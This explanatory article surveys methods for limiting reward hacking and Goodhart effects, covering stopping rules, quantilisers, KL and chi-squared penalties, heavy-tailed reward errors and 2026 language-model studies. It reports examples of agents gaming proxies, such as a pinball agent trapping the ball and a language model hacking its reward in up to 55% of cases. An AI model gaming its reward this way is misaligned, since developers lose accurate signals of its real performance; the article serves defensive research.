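*IR³* (2026) proposes a more automatic repair for language models. It separates an estimate of the reward into a clean part and a part that encourages reward hacking. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone or subtract the hacking part as a penalty. They can also set a limit on hacking, with a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds it. All of these options depend on an accurate separation, because any fault left in the clean part will remain after the repair.

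### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. Designers can apply it without observing true utility, as long as they have an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward.

The rule comes from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the agent takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they differ, and if it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

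An agent that improves its proxy by the steepest route first moves in the proxy's direction. This also increases true reward if the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90° apart. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction. If the path ends up more than 90° from the true reward's direction, true reward falls.

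Suppose designers know that the proxy and true rewards are at most 30° apart. As long as the agent's path stays within 60° of the proxy's direction, it is within 90° of every possible true reward, so true reward can't fall. At 60°, the proxy rises at half its fastest possible rate. The designers should therefore stop optimising when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below half its maximum. If the rewards are at most θ apart, the cut-off is sin θ times the maximum.

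Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops the agent as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even though most would still be rising. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as much harm as it would without the rule.

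### Aiming for a set level

Designers could also tell an agent to reach a certain proxy score instead of the highest one. A shopping problem shows what this can and can't achieve. An agent divides a household's budget among several goods, and true utility is the sum of each good's weight times the logarithm of its share of the budget. The best budget gives each good a share proportional to its weight. If the agent maximises a proxy with the wrong weights, the household loses:

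loss = C × Σ s × ln(s / ŝ)

Here C is the total of the true weights, s is the share a good should get, and ŝ is the share the agent gives it. The sum is the KL divergence between the right budget and the actual one. It has no upper limit, so a proxy that gives almost no weight to something the household needs can do enormous damage.

Suppose the household gives food and medicine a weight of 1 each, but the proxy gives food nine times the weight of medicine. The maximiser spends 90% of the budget on food. Now suppose we lower the target to the proxy score of an equal split. Exactly two budgets have that score.

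| What the agent does | Share spent on food | Loss of true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the proxy | 90% | 1.02 |
| Hits the lower score with more medicine | 50% | 0 |
| Hits the lower score with less medicine | 99.9% | 5.54 |
| Picks at random from budgets with at least that score | 50% to 99.9% | 0.60 on average |

The lower target allows both the ideal budget and one far worse than the maximiser's, so the result depends on how the agent chooses between them. Picking at random does better than maximising here, but not always. In simulations with 1,000 random budgets ranked from lowest to highest score, the highest-scoring budget was still the best choice on average when the errors in the weights were moderate. With much larger errors, average true utility rose until about the 950th budget and fell sharply over the last 50.

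An agent that only has to reach a certain score might do so by building another agent that maximises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes this problem and a design by Jessica Taylor that may avoid it.

### Quantilisers

Taylor's 2016 design, the quantiliser, starts with a probability distribution over actions that people trust, such as how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the person might do. The agent is unlikely to build a maximiser if the person would hardly ever do so.

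No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a harm of 1, and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of one in a million. With q = 0.01, the agent's expected harm is at most 100 times as large, or one in ten thousand. Expected harm reaches this limit if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. A maximiser would certainly cause the catastrophe if a harmful action scored highest.

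The table assumes that the proxy scores of the trusted actions follow a normal distribution:

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the person's | Highest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1 |

Going from the top 1% to the top 0.01% improves the score by about half but raises the limit on harm 100-fold. The factor of 1/q also limits the benefits. If one in a billion of a person's actions would lead to a cure for cancer, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would find the cure at most once in ten million attempts.

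In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) explains when quantilization is the best available protection. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if the proxy can omit harms but not benefits. If the proxy can also omit unlimited benefits, the guarantee disappears. Suppose half of the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half have a hidden harm of a million. These cancel out on average, but the top 1% as ranked by the proxy could consist entirely of harmful actions. In such cases, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

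Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution and proxies that were easy to exploit. One proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilisers outperformed the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilisers could only learn an approximate copy of the best demonstrations, which the theory doesn't allow for.

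Another weakness of quantilisers is that the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. If a quantiliser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 independent decisions, compared with 1% for the trusted person.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. But designers still have to estimate the expected harm of the trusted distribution and decide how much risk to accept. The figure of one in a million above is invented, and people rarely have enough data to estimate the real figure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

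### KL penalties and heavy tails

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. They find that whether the penalty protects against this error depends on how common very large errors are.

Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. A model can then earn a much higher average reward by occasionally giving an answer with an extreme error, even though its overall behaviour barely changes.

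Suppose the original model's answer has an error above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model gives such answers with probability 1/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| t | Original frequency | Frequency after training | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.013 |
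| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.0017 |

The penalty shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at about 1.5. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.0017 would allow a gain of only about 0.06.

All of the gain in the table comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that true utility ends up no higher than the original model's, not necessarily that anything terrible happens. They prove a similar result for an agent that picks at random from all actions above a high reward threshold, so aiming for a set reward level doesn't avoid the problem.

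If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided true utility has no upper limit. This can fail if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility but are not independent of it. Suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with true utility between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The highest rewards then go to mediocre answers with large errors, and selecting for ever higher rewards brings average true utility back to zero.

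Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found their rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme rewards. A model that used the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain why optimising such reward models eventually lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier reason is that errors and quality aren't independent.

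Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but the cap can also misspecify the objective. If a stock-trading agent's reward ignored gains and losses beyond a certain size, the agent would have no reason to prefer a loss of that size to a far larger one.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which punishes rare extremes much more heavily. If p is an outcome's new probability and q is its old one, then:

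χ² = Σ p² / q − 1

Across the four trained models in the table above, KL divergence falls towards zero, but χ² divergence rises from about 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

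Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so true reward might fall.

The guarantee requires a high r. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can have a χ² of 99, and if proxy scores are normal, its proxy gain is 2.67. The formula then guarantees an improvement only if r is above 0.96. With q = 0.1, r has to be above 0.81. The formula also requires finite standard deviations, so it does not cover distributions with the heaviest tails.

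Their other proposal is to penalise an agent for departing from the trusted policy in the situations it reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the trusted policy, so a penalty on actions alone stays small, but the patient's glucose level drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

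The table shows the true reward that different methods achieved, where higher is better:

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
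| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. The χ² penalty prevented this. In traffic control and blood glucose control, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. For the chatbot, it had only a small advantage over the standard KL penalty.

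These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't measure true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. They could use the theory to set the strength from r, but they would have to estimate r too. The χ² and situation-based penalties did tend to work over a wider range of strengths, so a bad guess would do less harm with them.

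### Tests on language models in 2026

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restrains training by steering the model towards "flat" regions, where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward, and argues that reward models are more accurate there. This worked better than a KL penalty in several experiments. The trained models focused less on the format of their answers to maths problems, and they didn't learn to exploit a language model that was grading them. They also won more comparisons in ordinary RLHF, but GPT judged those comparisons, so the measure of success was another proxy.

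Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried a narrower KL penalty that discourages changes to a chosen persona, the character a model adopts under a particular prompt. After reinforcement learning without this penalty, their model hacked its reward 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, hacking fell to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

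An ordinary KL penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike, so a penalty that targets the harmful changes may preserve more of the useful ones. But Zhao and colleagues could check that their penalty had worked because they could measure the hacking they wanted to prevent. Developers can't do this for a fault they don't know about.
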